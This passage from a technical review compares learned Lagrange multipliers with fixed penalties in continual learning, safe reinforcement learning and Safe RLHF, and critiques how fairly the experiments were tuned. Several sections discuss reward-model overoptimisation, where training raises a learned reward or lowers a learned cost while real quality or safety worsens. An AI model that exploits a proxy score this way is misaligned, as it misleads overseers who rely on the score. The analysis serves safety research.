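5. Add ρ(θ − z) to each multiplier, move the anchors to match the new weights, and return to step 4.

This is an augmented Lagrangian with ρ = 0.02. The anchor makes it selective. Substituting the formula for z gives

θ − z = s(θ − θ*), where s = F_old / (F_old + F_new)

so s is the old tasks' share of the weight's total importance. Suppose two weights have both moved by 0.1. If the first has an old importance of 9 and a new importance of 1, its gap from the anchor is 0.09. If the second has these importances the other way round, its gap is 0.01. The first weight's multiplier therefore grows nine times as fast.

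SAMBAR's constraint, θ = z, allows no tolerance. For any weight that mattered to the old tasks, it holds only when θ = θ*. If training ran until it satisfied the constraint exactly, it would return those weights to their starting values and undo most or all of the new learning. SAMBAR can learn because the pressure on weights that matter little to the old tasks builds slowly, and training stops before they return. The number of training steps therefore implicitly limits forgetting, as an explicit tolerance does in other methods.

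### Four combinations and their results

The main experiment began with a π0.5 model trained on 32 simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The model then learned three new tasks in turn: putting a pot on a stove, putting a bowl in a drawer and putting a bottle on a rack. The table gives success rates after the third new task, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | 32 old tasks | Pot | Bowl | Bottle |
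|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.9% | 0% | 60% | 84% |
| Fixed penalty, all weights equal | 58.3% | 0% | 42% | 80% |
| Fixed penalty, weighted by importance (EWC) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Multipliers, all weights equal | 89.8% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Multipliers, weighted by importance (SAMBAR) | 88.2% | 84% | 70% | 82% |
| Replay of old demonstrations | 95.4% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

The middle four rows are an *ablation*, an experiment that adds or removes one part of a method at a time. Multipliers without importance weighting preserved the old tasks but left the model unable to learn new ones. Adding importance weighting let the model learn new tasks and lowered performance on the old ones by only 1.6 points. Among the methods that didn't use old demonstrations, only SAMBAR produced a model that could still do the first new task after learning the third.

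Replay did even better than SAMBAR in every column. It drew half of its training examples from the new task and half from old ones, which amounts to a fixed weight. SAMBAR's advantage therefore matters mainly when the old demonstrations are unavailable, as they often are to someone who buys a trained robot.

Forgetting also depended on the starting model. When π0.5 had first trained on 117 tasks instead of 32, it forgot little under most methods. Without protection against forgetting, its success rate on old tasks went from 93.2% to between 80.7% and 93.2% after it learned one new task. With SAMBAR, the rate afterward was between 90.7% and 94.3%, but LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network, did better than SAMBAR at both retention and learning on one of the three new tasks.

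### What a shared strength of 0.02 means

The ablation used the same strength, 0.02, for all four versions without tuning each one separately, even though this number means something different in each. This weakens the apparent evidence that multipliers are far better than fixed penalties.

In the fixed penalty with equal weights, 0.02 sets the strength of the pull towards the old value, so the pull on a weight that has moved by 0.1 stays at 0.002 however long training lasts. In the multiplier version, 0.02 is also the dual step size. If the weight stays 0.1 away for 1,000 steps, its multiplier reaches 2, a thousand times the fixed pull. The multiplier version was therefore bound to protect the old tasks more strongly, and a fixed penalty of 2 or 20 might have done the same. Without results for several fixed strengths, we can't tell how much of the improvement from 58.3% to 89.8% comes from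 adapting the penalty and how much from making it stronger.

EWC was at an even greater disadvantage because it multiplies 0.02 by each weight's raw importance, which can be tiny. If a typical importance were one in a million, EWC's pull would be a million times weaker than the equal-weight penalty's. SAMBAR avoids this by using a ratio of two importances, which cancels out their overall scale. The results fit this explanation, since EWC kept 0% of the old tasks, while a model with no protection kept 12.9%. That would be strange if EWC's penalty had any real strength. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced EWC, they chose its strength by a search.

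The most informative ablation would be a fixed penalty, with a tuned strength, on the distance to SAMBAR's own anchor, but this is also missing. SAMBAR compares a weight's old and new importance, while EWC considers only the old, so moving from EWC to SAMBAR changes the weighting as well as adding multipliers. The fixed penalty would separate these two changes, and this simpler method might work nearly as well as SAMBAR.

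SAMBAR also trained for 20,000 steps per task, compared with 10,000 for the other methods, because its multipliers take time to build up. The extra steps gave it more time to learn each new task. They may also have produced more saved versions to choose from, since the paper reports the best saved version of each model. The longer training doesn't necessarily favour SAMBAR on retention, because a poorly protected model would probably forget more with extra training.

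EWC did better in tests on a real robot arm than in simulation. After learning two new tasks with either EWC or SAMBAR, the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts at its four old tasks. On the new tasks, EWC succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts and then 2 of 5, and SAMBAR in 4 of 5 both times. The methods differ by only two attempts, too few to draw a conclusion from. But EWC kept 0% of the old tasks in simulation and 100% on the real arm, so the simulated result reflects the chosen penalty strength more than EWC itself.

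### The cost of tuning

Even if a well-tuned fixed penalty can match a multiplier, the multiplier may still be worth using because it saves the tuning. Ramirez and colleagues measured how much tuning it saved on a digit classifier limited to at most half of its connections being active. A larger penalty weight removes more connections, so they could search for the right weight by bisection, repeatedly trying the midpoint between a weight that was too small and one that was too large.

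| Run | Penalty weight | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Starting point | 1 | 25.3% |
| 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The bisection search took five runs, or seven with the two starting points, and the last run was still slightly over the limit. Earlier work had shown that a constrained method could solve the problem in one run. At about 8 minutes per run, the search took nearly an hour of computing, compared with 8 minutes for the constrained method. The search is harder with several limits, because bisection works on only one weight at a time.

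This example doesn't show that the tuning was worthwhile, though. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so the network that kept a quarter of its connections was practically as accurate on the training data as the carefully tuned one. A designer who tried a weight of 1 first could have skipped further tuning.

A learned multiplier also requires choosing a setting, the dual step size. Ramirez and colleagues compared tuning this step size with tuning a fixed penalty weight on a small problem in which a classifier had to put at least 70% of its examples in one class. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, for both settings. Only one penalty weight, 2.15, came near the target, with 76% in the class. The others gave about 50% or about 100%. But 15 of the 20 dual step sizes, from 0.002 upwards, ended within a quarter of a percentage point of 70%.

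A finer search between 1 and 2.15 would probably have found a better penalty weight, but this is still strong evidence that the step size is easier to choose than the penalty weight on this problem. The evidence is less clear for robots. PID gains are also a dual setting, and a bad choice of 0.0001 on the goal task led to a cost of almost three times the limit.

The extra computation per run is small. Ramirez and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.6% for the digit classifier and 5.2% for the smaller problem, both roughly within the normal variation in running time.

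### Robots under attack

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) compared learned multipliers with fixed penalties on a related problem, choosing hyperparameters by grid search. They trained HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d to keep working when an attacker slightly alters their sensor readings. Existing methods add a fixed penalty for vulnerability to such attacks. Andam and colleagues turned three of these methods into constrained versions with learned multipliers. Two of them limit how much an attack may reduce the robot's return, and the third requires that performance under attack never get worse between updates.

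They tested each robot against 2,328 trained attackers. Comparing each constrained version with its closest fixed-penalty counterpart on all three robots gives nine pairs, and the multiplier had the better worst-case return in six. The differences varied widely. On Walker2d, one multiplier version scored 3,866 against 401 for the fixed penalty, while another scored 1,603 against 4,444. One of the six wins was by only 6 points out of more than 1,100.

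This result slightly favours multipliers. The constrained versions also rescale the gradients, which the fixed penalties don't, so the multiplier may not account for all of the improvement. Andam and colleagues report the best robot from each search, so it is unclear how often a typical training run does as well. Training the constrained versions also took 14% to 19% longer, mostly because of the rescaling.

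The limit also needed tuning. One version scored 888 on HalfCheetah when it could lose at most 10% of its return under attack, 4,680 when it could lose 20%, and 3,769 when it could lose 50%. A designer who has to meet a real requirement can't choose the tolerance that trains best.

### A language model that missed its limit

A learned multiplier can also do worse than equal weights. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of training language models on several goals at once. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model answered prompts with requirements that a program can check. The Lagrangian method maximised the share of requirements the model followed while keeping a helpfulness score of at least 0.70 and a conciseness score of at least 0.85.

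The model followed 75.5% of the requirements, the highest share of any method, and scored 0.736 for helpfulness. But it scored only 0.582 for conciseness, far below the limit. With equal fixed weights on all three goals, the model followed 69.3% of the requirements and scored 0.715 for helpfulness and 0.904 for conciseness. It met both limits even though this method did not use the limits.

One possible cause is that the multiplier grows slowly. It starts at 0 with a step size of 0.01, so with a shortfall of 0.27 it grows by 0.0027 per step. At that rate it takes about 370 steps to reach 1, the value at which conciseness counts as much as the main goal. Lu and Jiang used only this step size.

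The definition of conciseness may also be to blame. An answer counts as concise if it is shorter than the average of all training answers so far. Once answers settle at a steady length, the average approaches that length and only somewhat more than half of them will be shorter, which is about what the Lagrangian model scored. To keep the share above 0.85, the model has to keep its answers well below their past average length. This becomes harder as training goes on, because the average keeps falling, and a multiplier can't enforce a limit that keeps tightening.

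On mathematics problems, the Lagrangian method did better on its main goal, correctness. In a single run, a model of the same size ended with 44% of answers correct, compared with about 36% for equal weights over three runs. Its answers were also much longer, so the method again seems to have improved the main goal at the expense of conciseness.

### What a fair comparison needs

The experiments differ most in how much tuning each method received. Spoor and colleagues tried 25 values for the fixed weights but only one setting for PID control, while *SAMBAR* used the same untuned number for every version. A fairer test would give each method the same number of trial runs, say 30 per task, to tune its penalty weights, dual step sizes or PID gains. The final comparison should then use new seeds, so that a lucky trial run doesn't determine the result.

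A comparison should also cover several limits on each task, because on most of the robot tasks the best method depended on the limit. Spoor and colleagues recommend choosing one limit from a steep part of the return-cost curve and another from a flatter part, such as 15 and 40 for the goal task. The equivalent for continual learning is to run each method at several strengths and plot success on old tasks against success on new ones. If SAMBAR's curve lay above the curve for a fixed penalty with the same anchor, that would show that its multipliers achieve something a stronger penalty can't.

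Results should include every seed and the share of runs that met the limit. Ten seeds are enough to compare averages but not to show that a method is reliable. If all ten runs meet the limit, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 5% takes 59 runs that all meet the limit.

Another control that would take little compute is to retrain with the learned weights held fixed. Lu and Jiang did this with their own method, COVER, which raises a goal's weight when answers that score well on it aren't getting enough reinforcement. When they retrained the model with COVER's average weights held fixed, the share of requirements followed fell from 71.4% to 67.6%, but helpfulness rose from 0.729 to 0.764, so this is weak evidence that the timing of weight changes matters. The same control would work well for robots. Researchers could take the final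 multiplier from a learned run and train new robots with that value fixed from the start. If the new robots did as well as the originals, one learned run could replace the sweep of fixed weights. If they did worse, changing the weight during training would be useful in itself.

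## Does the measured limit capture the harm?

Experiments on constrained training usually count a run as a success if its final average cost is within the limit. For the Point robot, the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode. Suppose the robot avoids every hazard in 95 of 100 episodes and spends 500 steps in hazards in each of the other five. Its average cost is 5 × 500/100 = 25, so it meets the limit. A robot that spends exactly 25 steps in hazards in every episode has the same average, so a multiplier that responds only to the average responds the same way to both.

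A limit on average cost restricts disasters slightly. If no episode can have a negative cost, an average of 25 means that at most 5% of episodes can have a cost of 500 or more. That protection disappears when the cost is a score that can go below zero, because many very safe results can offset a terrible one.

### Limiting how often a budget is broken

A designer could instead require the cost to exceed 25 in at most 1% of episodes. The erratic robot would fail this test, since its cost exceeds 25 in 5% of episodes. Training needs little change. Each episode gets a new cost of 1 if its original cost exceeds 25 and 0 if it doesn't, and dual ascent limits the average of this new cost to 0.01.

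Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, apply this idea to language models that carry out tasks over many turns. The agent's budget of tokens, tool calls or steps varies between episodes, and the agent sees how much is left at every turn. Lamb and colleagues point out that if training pools all the budgets into one constraint, an agent can exceed the tight budgets and make up for it by staying under the generous ones. For example, if half the budgets are 10 steps and half are 50, an agent that always takes 20 steps is below the average budget of 30 but exceeds every 10-step budget. They therefore set a separate limit on the rate of overspending at each budget, with its own multiplier.

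A limit on how often an agent goes over budget counts an overspend of one step the same as an overspend of a thousand. One method, Dual, adds a second penalty that grows with the size of the overspend. Of the eleven training objectives compared, Dual had the smallest average gap to the best method at each budget. But a fixed penalty, which gives a reward of −1 to any episode that goes over, was generally best at keeping agents within budget. Each setting had only one random seed, so small differences between methods mean little. The learned penalties are also capped, so a multiplier can stop rising while the agent is still over its limit.

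*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits the whole distribution of costs. It aims for a language model's answers to exceed any given cost level no more often than a reference model's do. Many mild answers then can't offset a few terrible ones, as they can under a limit on the average. The resulting model gave less harmful answers than one trained with an average limit, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and was about as helpful. However, the limit depends on the reference model, so if the reference gives a terrible answer to one prompt in a thousand, the new model may do so too.

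### A limit for every state

The strictest version requires safety at every step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this through F(x), the discounted number of unsafe steps ahead of a robot that starts in state x. If F(x) is zero, the robot never enters an unsafe state from there, so the paper requires F(x) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state.

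This creates a separate constraint for each state, and a robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states. A single multiplier would penalize risk equally in every state, which Zhang and colleagues say makes a robot too cautious in open space and not cautious enough near hazards. A *multiplier network* instead takes the state as input and outputs the multiplier for that state.

Earlier multiplier networks trained by gradient ascent and oscillated badly. They have the same delay as an ordinary multiplier, and the network can also spread an update to other states or change its size. Suppose a simple network computes each multiplier as a weight w times a feature of the state, and the feature is 1 beside a hazard and 0.8 in a safe spot nearby. If the excess beside the hazard is 1 and the step size is 0.5, w rises by 0.5. The multiplier beside the hazard rises by 0.5, as intended,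 but the one in the safe spot also rises by 0.4, even though that spot is safe. If the feature beside the hazard were 3, w would rise by 1.5 and the multiplier there would rise by 4.5, nine times the intended amount.

Once the robot has learned to avoid a hazard, it collects less data there, and later updates can erase the high multipliers that the network had learned to keep it away. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, so the problem that continual learning tries to prevent can also occur inside a safety mechanism.

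Their remedy, ALaM, works as follows:

1. Train the policy on an augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic term reacts to a violation at once.
2. After every 200 policy updates, calculate a target for each sampled state, max(0, λ(x) + ρ × excess), where ρ is the strength of the quadratic term.
3. Train the multiplier network to match these targets, in the same way as a network that learns to predict any other number.
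4. If the overall violation is above 1/ρ, raise ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

In the example, the target beside the hazard rises and the target in the safe spot stays the same. A network with enough capacity can fit both.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. It had the best overall balance of return and cost, ahead of a single multiplier, PID control and a plain multiplier network. When they went back to gradient ascent for the multiplier network but kept the quadratic term, training oscillated more, and return and safety both got worse. The learned multipliers also made physical sense, because as the robot's speed rose, they increased in the area around each obstacle where a fast robot would no longer have room to brake.

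In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 rather than zero to avoid overcautious policies. F can't be negative, so with a limit of zero the multipliers could rise but never fall. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a limit of 0.1 permits about one unsafe step in 1,000 over the long run, which is much stricter than a limit of 25. But it also permits a 10% chance of an unsafe step right now, so it still limits an average over what might happen next from each state. The convergence proof assumes that the return and F have convenient shapes as functions of the policy, which a neural network doesn't guarantee. The results are average costs per episode, so they don't show directly whether the method prevents rare disasters.

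### Safe RLHF and the learned cost

Nobody can count the harm in a paragraph exactly, the way a simulator can count steps inside a circle, so in *Safe RLHF* Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a model to estimate it. As far as they knew, their work was the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model of the time.

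Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question was how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer would win on helpfulness and a refusal would win on harmlessness. Separating the questions made the job clearer, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

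Two models learned from these labels. The reward model R learned to score the more helpful answer in each pair higher by minimising −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where σ turns the difference into a probability. The cost model learned in the same way to score the more harmful answer higher. An extra term in its loss pushed the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

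Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. The average allows the offsetting described above. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15 average −3, which meets the limit they used in later rounds.

The multiplier update was

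new ln λ = ln λ + αλ × (average cost − limit)

This is dual ascent on the logarithm of λ with step size α, so the multiplier stays positive. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 2, λ grows by about 8% if it starts at 1, but by only 0.8% if it starts at 0.1. A multiplier that has shrunk during a safe period therefore grows slowly if harmful answers return.

The researchers ran the whole process three times. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model with adversarial prompts and added the successful ones to the data. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of the final model's answers on the evaluation set as harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. Judging by human ratings, people would prefer the final model's answers to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

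The drop in harmful answers is good evidence because people rather than the cost model measured it. But the drop doesn't show how much the multiplier contributed, since the prompts, the labels, the cost model and the limit all changed between rounds. A comparison in the first round isolates the multiplier better. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the learned multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgments.

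The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or harmful in the first round, but only about 85% in later rounds, when the data included adversarial prompts. Limiting its score therefore limits harm only roughly, and optimisation may make the limit less accurate by favouring harmful answers that the model scores as safe.

Others soon adapted the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same alternating updates for models that handle images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty.

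### Limiting the score itself

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2022 that training a language model on a learned reward improves its text only up to a point, after which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the text falls. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues use constraints to keep training from going past that point.

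They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate evaluation score, the average of several other measures of language quality, stood in for human judgment. When they trained on one reward at a time, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak the *proxy point*. Because the two rewards affect each other, the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks. They had to fit a surface to data from ten runs to find that pair.

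Their most successful method reverses the usual objective by keeping the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2, subject to both rewards being equal to their proxy points. An equality constraint needs a multiplier that can go negative, so that training pushes a reward back down once it overshoots. This method ended with a better evaluation score than ordinary PPO with tuned fixed weights and held up better when training ran three times as long.

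Setting both targets 10% too low made the score level off early, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimisation again. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets within a single run by periodically checking the evaluation score. Either way, someone needs at least occasional access to the true measure. This is hard to avoid, because a developer can find out where a score stops being trustworthy only by comparing it with a better measure.

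The same reasoning probably applies to a cost model. Tightening the limit on a learned cost should reduce harm at first, but past some point the model may only be learning to lower the predicted cost without doing less harm.

### One multiplier for a finished model

Safe RLHF retrains the language model for every new limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that works without changing the model's weights. LARA finds one multiplier in advance and uses it to choose among answers as the model produces them.

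To find the multiplier, they took 2,000 prompts and had the model write 20 answers to each. For a trial value of λ, each answer gets a weight proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), where r is its reward, c is its cost and β controls how far the weighting may depart from the model's usual behaviour. The weighted average cost estimates how harmful the answers would be at that λ. Since this average can only fall as λ rises, a binary search finds the λ that just meets the limit.

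In use, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and LARA picks the one with the highest r − λc. Here is a made-up case with three answers:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.6 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full but dangerous | 5 | 4 | **5** | 2.6 | −3 |
| Useful and careful | 3 | −4 | 3 | **5.4** | 11 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | −8 | 0 | 4.8 | **16** |

Without a multiplier, the dangerous answer wins, and with too large a multiplier the refusal does. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a limit of −4, the search gave λ = 0.605. Chittepu and colleagues repeated it for other limits, choosing the best of 20 answers each time:

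| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | limit impossible to meet |

As expected of a price, the multiplier is zero for the loosest limits and shoots up near the lowest cost the model can reach.

A theorem also bounds the error in the multiplier, but it is of little practical use with 20 answers per prompt, and the measured results are much better evidence. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers multipliers up to 1, one term of the bound on the error in average cost is already about 345.

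The results depend on which model rates the answers, though. On 1,024 test prompts, a separate cost model rated answers as very harmful at λ = 0, much safer at λ = 0.6 and only slightly safer still at λ = 2. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same methods, choosing among whole answers gave nearly the same harmlessness at all three values. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini conflates helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. They recommend trusting the learned models.

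That explanation is plausible, but the cost models used to choose and judge the answers may also share mistakes, which could make answers score as safer without being safer. The judging model came from the Safe RLHF project, and the choosing model was trained on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset labelled under the same scheme. Human labels on a few hundred of the answers would help to settle which explanation is right. Safe RLHF itself, which retrains the model, had the best overall trade-off according to both judges.

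### New data

A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data, even if the constrained quantity is measured accurately. Ramirez and colleagues list this among the main objections to their own case for constraints, and they add that fixed penalties don't solve the problem either.

Learned multipliers make the gap between measured and true rates of harm especially visible, because they tend to leave the model right at the edge of an active limit. Suppose a medical classifier may miss at most 5% of ill patients, and training stops when it misses exactly 20 of 400. Even if it hasn't memorised any of those patients, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be 7%. If it has memorised some, the true rate is probably higher than the measured 5%.

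Earlier results fit this pattern. GEM's protection for its worst-affected task mostly disappeared on new test images, small replay buffers give poor estimates of forgetting, and the driving model trained with Constrained GRPO missed all its 99% targets on test scenes. Lamb and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Training improved their agents' success within budget even for budgets the agents had never seen, and under step budgets the gains carried over to a new benchmark without retraining. But steps can be counted accurately on any benchmark, whereas a learned cost model can be wrong on unfamiliar input.

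Ramirez and colleagues call for stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and for better validation. A simple form of validation is to update the multipliers using the cost on separate examples, so the model can't satisfy the limit by memorising. Another option is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. For LARA, Chittepu and colleagues suggest redrawing the calibration prompts at random many times, finding the multiplier each time, and using one of the higher values. They offer this as a rule of thumb, without a proof. It would guard against an unlucky sample of prompts, but probably not against a kind of prompt missing from the sample.

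### Who sets the limit?

In principle a limit records a decision about how much harm is acceptable. In practice, the limits in this research come from several places:

| Work | Limit | Grounds for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Average cost score of 0, later −3 | A training setting chosen by the researchers |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Reward at its proxy point | Where a separate quality score peaked |
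| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 discounted unsafe steps | Loosened from zero to avoid overcaution |
| Chittepu and colleagues | −4 for Llama, 0.8 for Qwen | What each starting model could manage |
| Lamb and colleagues | Tokens, tool calls or steps | Stated by the user |

Only in the last row does the person who bears the burden set the limit, and that burden is computing effort. The fourth row is the most worrying precedent. Chittepu and colleagues gave Qwen a looser limit because its answers started out with higher costs, which is reasonable for testing a method. But a developer who did the same with a product would hold the more harmful model to an easier standard.

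A limit on a learned score is hard to interpret, unlike a limit on unsafe steps or missed diagnoses. People outside the project can't tell whether a limit of −3 is strict. If a cost model learns only from comparisons, zero has no fixed meaning either, because adding 5 to every score changes no comparison. A regulator or a hospital could discuss a limit such as "people label at most 1% of answers harmful".

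Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. In Safe RLHF, 70 crowdworkers applied the researchers' 14 categories. To get the job, they had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test, and the researchers rejected batches of labels that fell below the same level of agreement. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that demanding complete agreement could have introduced more of the researchers' biases. The crowdworkers agreed on safety only two thirds of the time, so a limit on the average score hides a good deal of disagreement.

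### Testing the link between cost and harm

The most direct test would be to train several models that differ only in their limit, then measure harm in a way not used in training. If harm falls each time the limit is tightened, the limit is working. If harm levels off or rises while the cost score keeps falling, the optimiser has started to exploit the score. Chittepu and colleagues varied the limit but measured only the learned cost, while Dai and colleagues had human labels but changed too many other things at once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking any model trained on a learned reward with fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

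A check that needs fewer human labels looks only at answers that the cost model rates as safe. Suppose people find that 5% of these answers are harmful before training and 15% afterwards. Training has then made the cost model less reliable on the answers it rates as safe, even if the total number of harmful answers has fallen. Developers could run this check during training and collect new labels when the harmful share starts to rise.

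For robots, researchers could replace painted circles with objects and record the force of each collision. The present rule assigns the same cost to 25 gentle brushes against a cushion as to 25 blows to a person's leg. Researchers should also publish the spread of costs, including the worst 1% of episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that a disaster happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes without one. In Safety Gym that is three million steps, less than a third of what Ray and colleagues used to train a single Point robot.

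## Can a model keep its safety limits while it learns new tasks?

A model learns safe behaviour through training, so later training can erase it. A robot that learned to obey a speed limit may break it after adapting to damage, and a language model that learned to refuse dangerous requests may answer them after fine-tuning on school maths. Standard methods from either field address only part of this problem, because safe reinforcement learning methods usually assume that the task stays the same, and continual learning methods usually don't limit harm.

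### The joint problem

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, combine the two problems into one. A robot learning task t should earn as much reward on it as possible, subject to three kinds of constraint:

- J_c ≤ d_t on task t, which limits harm now
- J_c ≤ dₖ on every earlier task k, which limits lost safety
- J_r ≥ (the best J_r reached on task k) − ε on every earlier task k, which limits lost skill

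A robot learning its third task, with one kind of cost, therefore has five constraints and could have five multipliers. The formal definition requires each limit to hold from every starting state, but the experiments measure averages.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which corrects each update, enforces only the first kind of constraint. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, is meant to help with the third. Neither deals directly with the second, which is also hard to check. A robot that has lost a leg can't run its current policy on an intact body, and its stored episodes show only what an earlier policy did. It can use them to check whether it would now act differently, but not how much harm the new actions would cause.

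### Running with a missing leg

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, ran the first of these experiments. Two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, had to run as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps, HalfCheetah lost or regained its front or back leg, and Ant lost or regained a pair of legs. The researchers removed whole legs because a single policy could cope with milder changes, such as a different mass or friction.

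Their own method, Safe EWC, trains PPO with the EWC penalty and replaces the reward r with r − 5c, where c is 1 when the robot is speeding. They chose the weight of 5 by dividing the highest reward of PPO with EWC by its highest cost. Safe EWC therefore penalizes network changes and harm with fixed weights, but sets no explicit limit on either.

On the intact HalfCheetah, PPO with EWC earned a final reward of 4,690 by exceeding the speed limit, with a total cost of 25,044. CPO's total cost was 787, but it lost an average of 47% of its reward each time the intact body returned. Safe EWC had a total cost of 680 and lost an average of 20% of its reward. The study didn't include plain PPO, so it couldn't separate EWC's apparent benefit from the effect of the underlying algorithm.

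The 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues filled this gap. It used the same robots in eight stages: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. It added a robot arm that closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with two million steps per task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

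The study also introduced Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC), which doesn't change the reward but changes how EWC measures each parameter's importance. Each sampled action counts in proportion to 1/(1 + cost), so a safe step counts fully and a speeding step counts half. This is meant to let the network forget what it did when it was unsafe.

Each cell below gives the final reward (or success rate), forgetting, and total cost, in that order, averaged over five seeds. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, as a share of the improvement the robot had made by learning it.

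| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079, 0.24, 7,368 | 3,282, 0.02, 9,181 | 89%, 0.44, 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536, 0.59, 496 | 2,709, 0.30, 886 | 85%, 0.56, 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554, 0.28, 831 | 2,676, 0.00, 1,010 | 12%, 0.03, 55,758 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 1,488, 0.24, 577 | 2,689, 0.01, 801 | 1%, −0.62, 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037, 0.24, 6,423 | 3,645, 0.01, 11,062 | 88%, 0.37, 130,253 |
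| Safe EWC | 1,631, 0.18, 393 | 2,690, 0.05, 312 | 14%, 0.07, 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067, 0.22, 6,294 | 3,740, 0.01, 11,209 | 79%, 0.51, 126,259 |

A replay method forgot the least on HalfCheetah (0.17) but earned a reward of only 505, and it ran out of memory on the other two robots.

On HalfCheetah, adding EWC to PPO did not change how much it forgot. The method with learned multipliers has no protection against forgetting, yet it also forgot far less than CPO. CPO's forgetting is therefore probably due more to its underlying algorithm, TRPO, or to its larger network and higher learning rate than to the lack of EWC.

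Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both running robots, but its target was stricter. HalfCheetah earns about one point per step for each metre per second of speed, and its limit is 3.21 m/s. With a penalty of 5 for each step over the limit, speeding earns more than staying at the limit only above about 8.2 m/s, which none of these robots came near. The penalty therefore effectively bans speeding, whereas CPO and the methods with learned multipliers were allowed an average cost of 25 per episode.

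The cost totals are enough to rank the methods but not to tell which ones met that limit. The totals are probably sums of averages recorded at intervals, rather than simple sums over a million steps. If they were simple sums, PPO's total of 20,007 on the intact HalfCheetah would mean 20 speeding steps per 1,000, which is within the limit. But PPO's final reward there was 3,892 over a standard 1,000-step episode, which implies an average speed of at least 3.9 m/s and suggests more speeding than that.

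### A mug on the table

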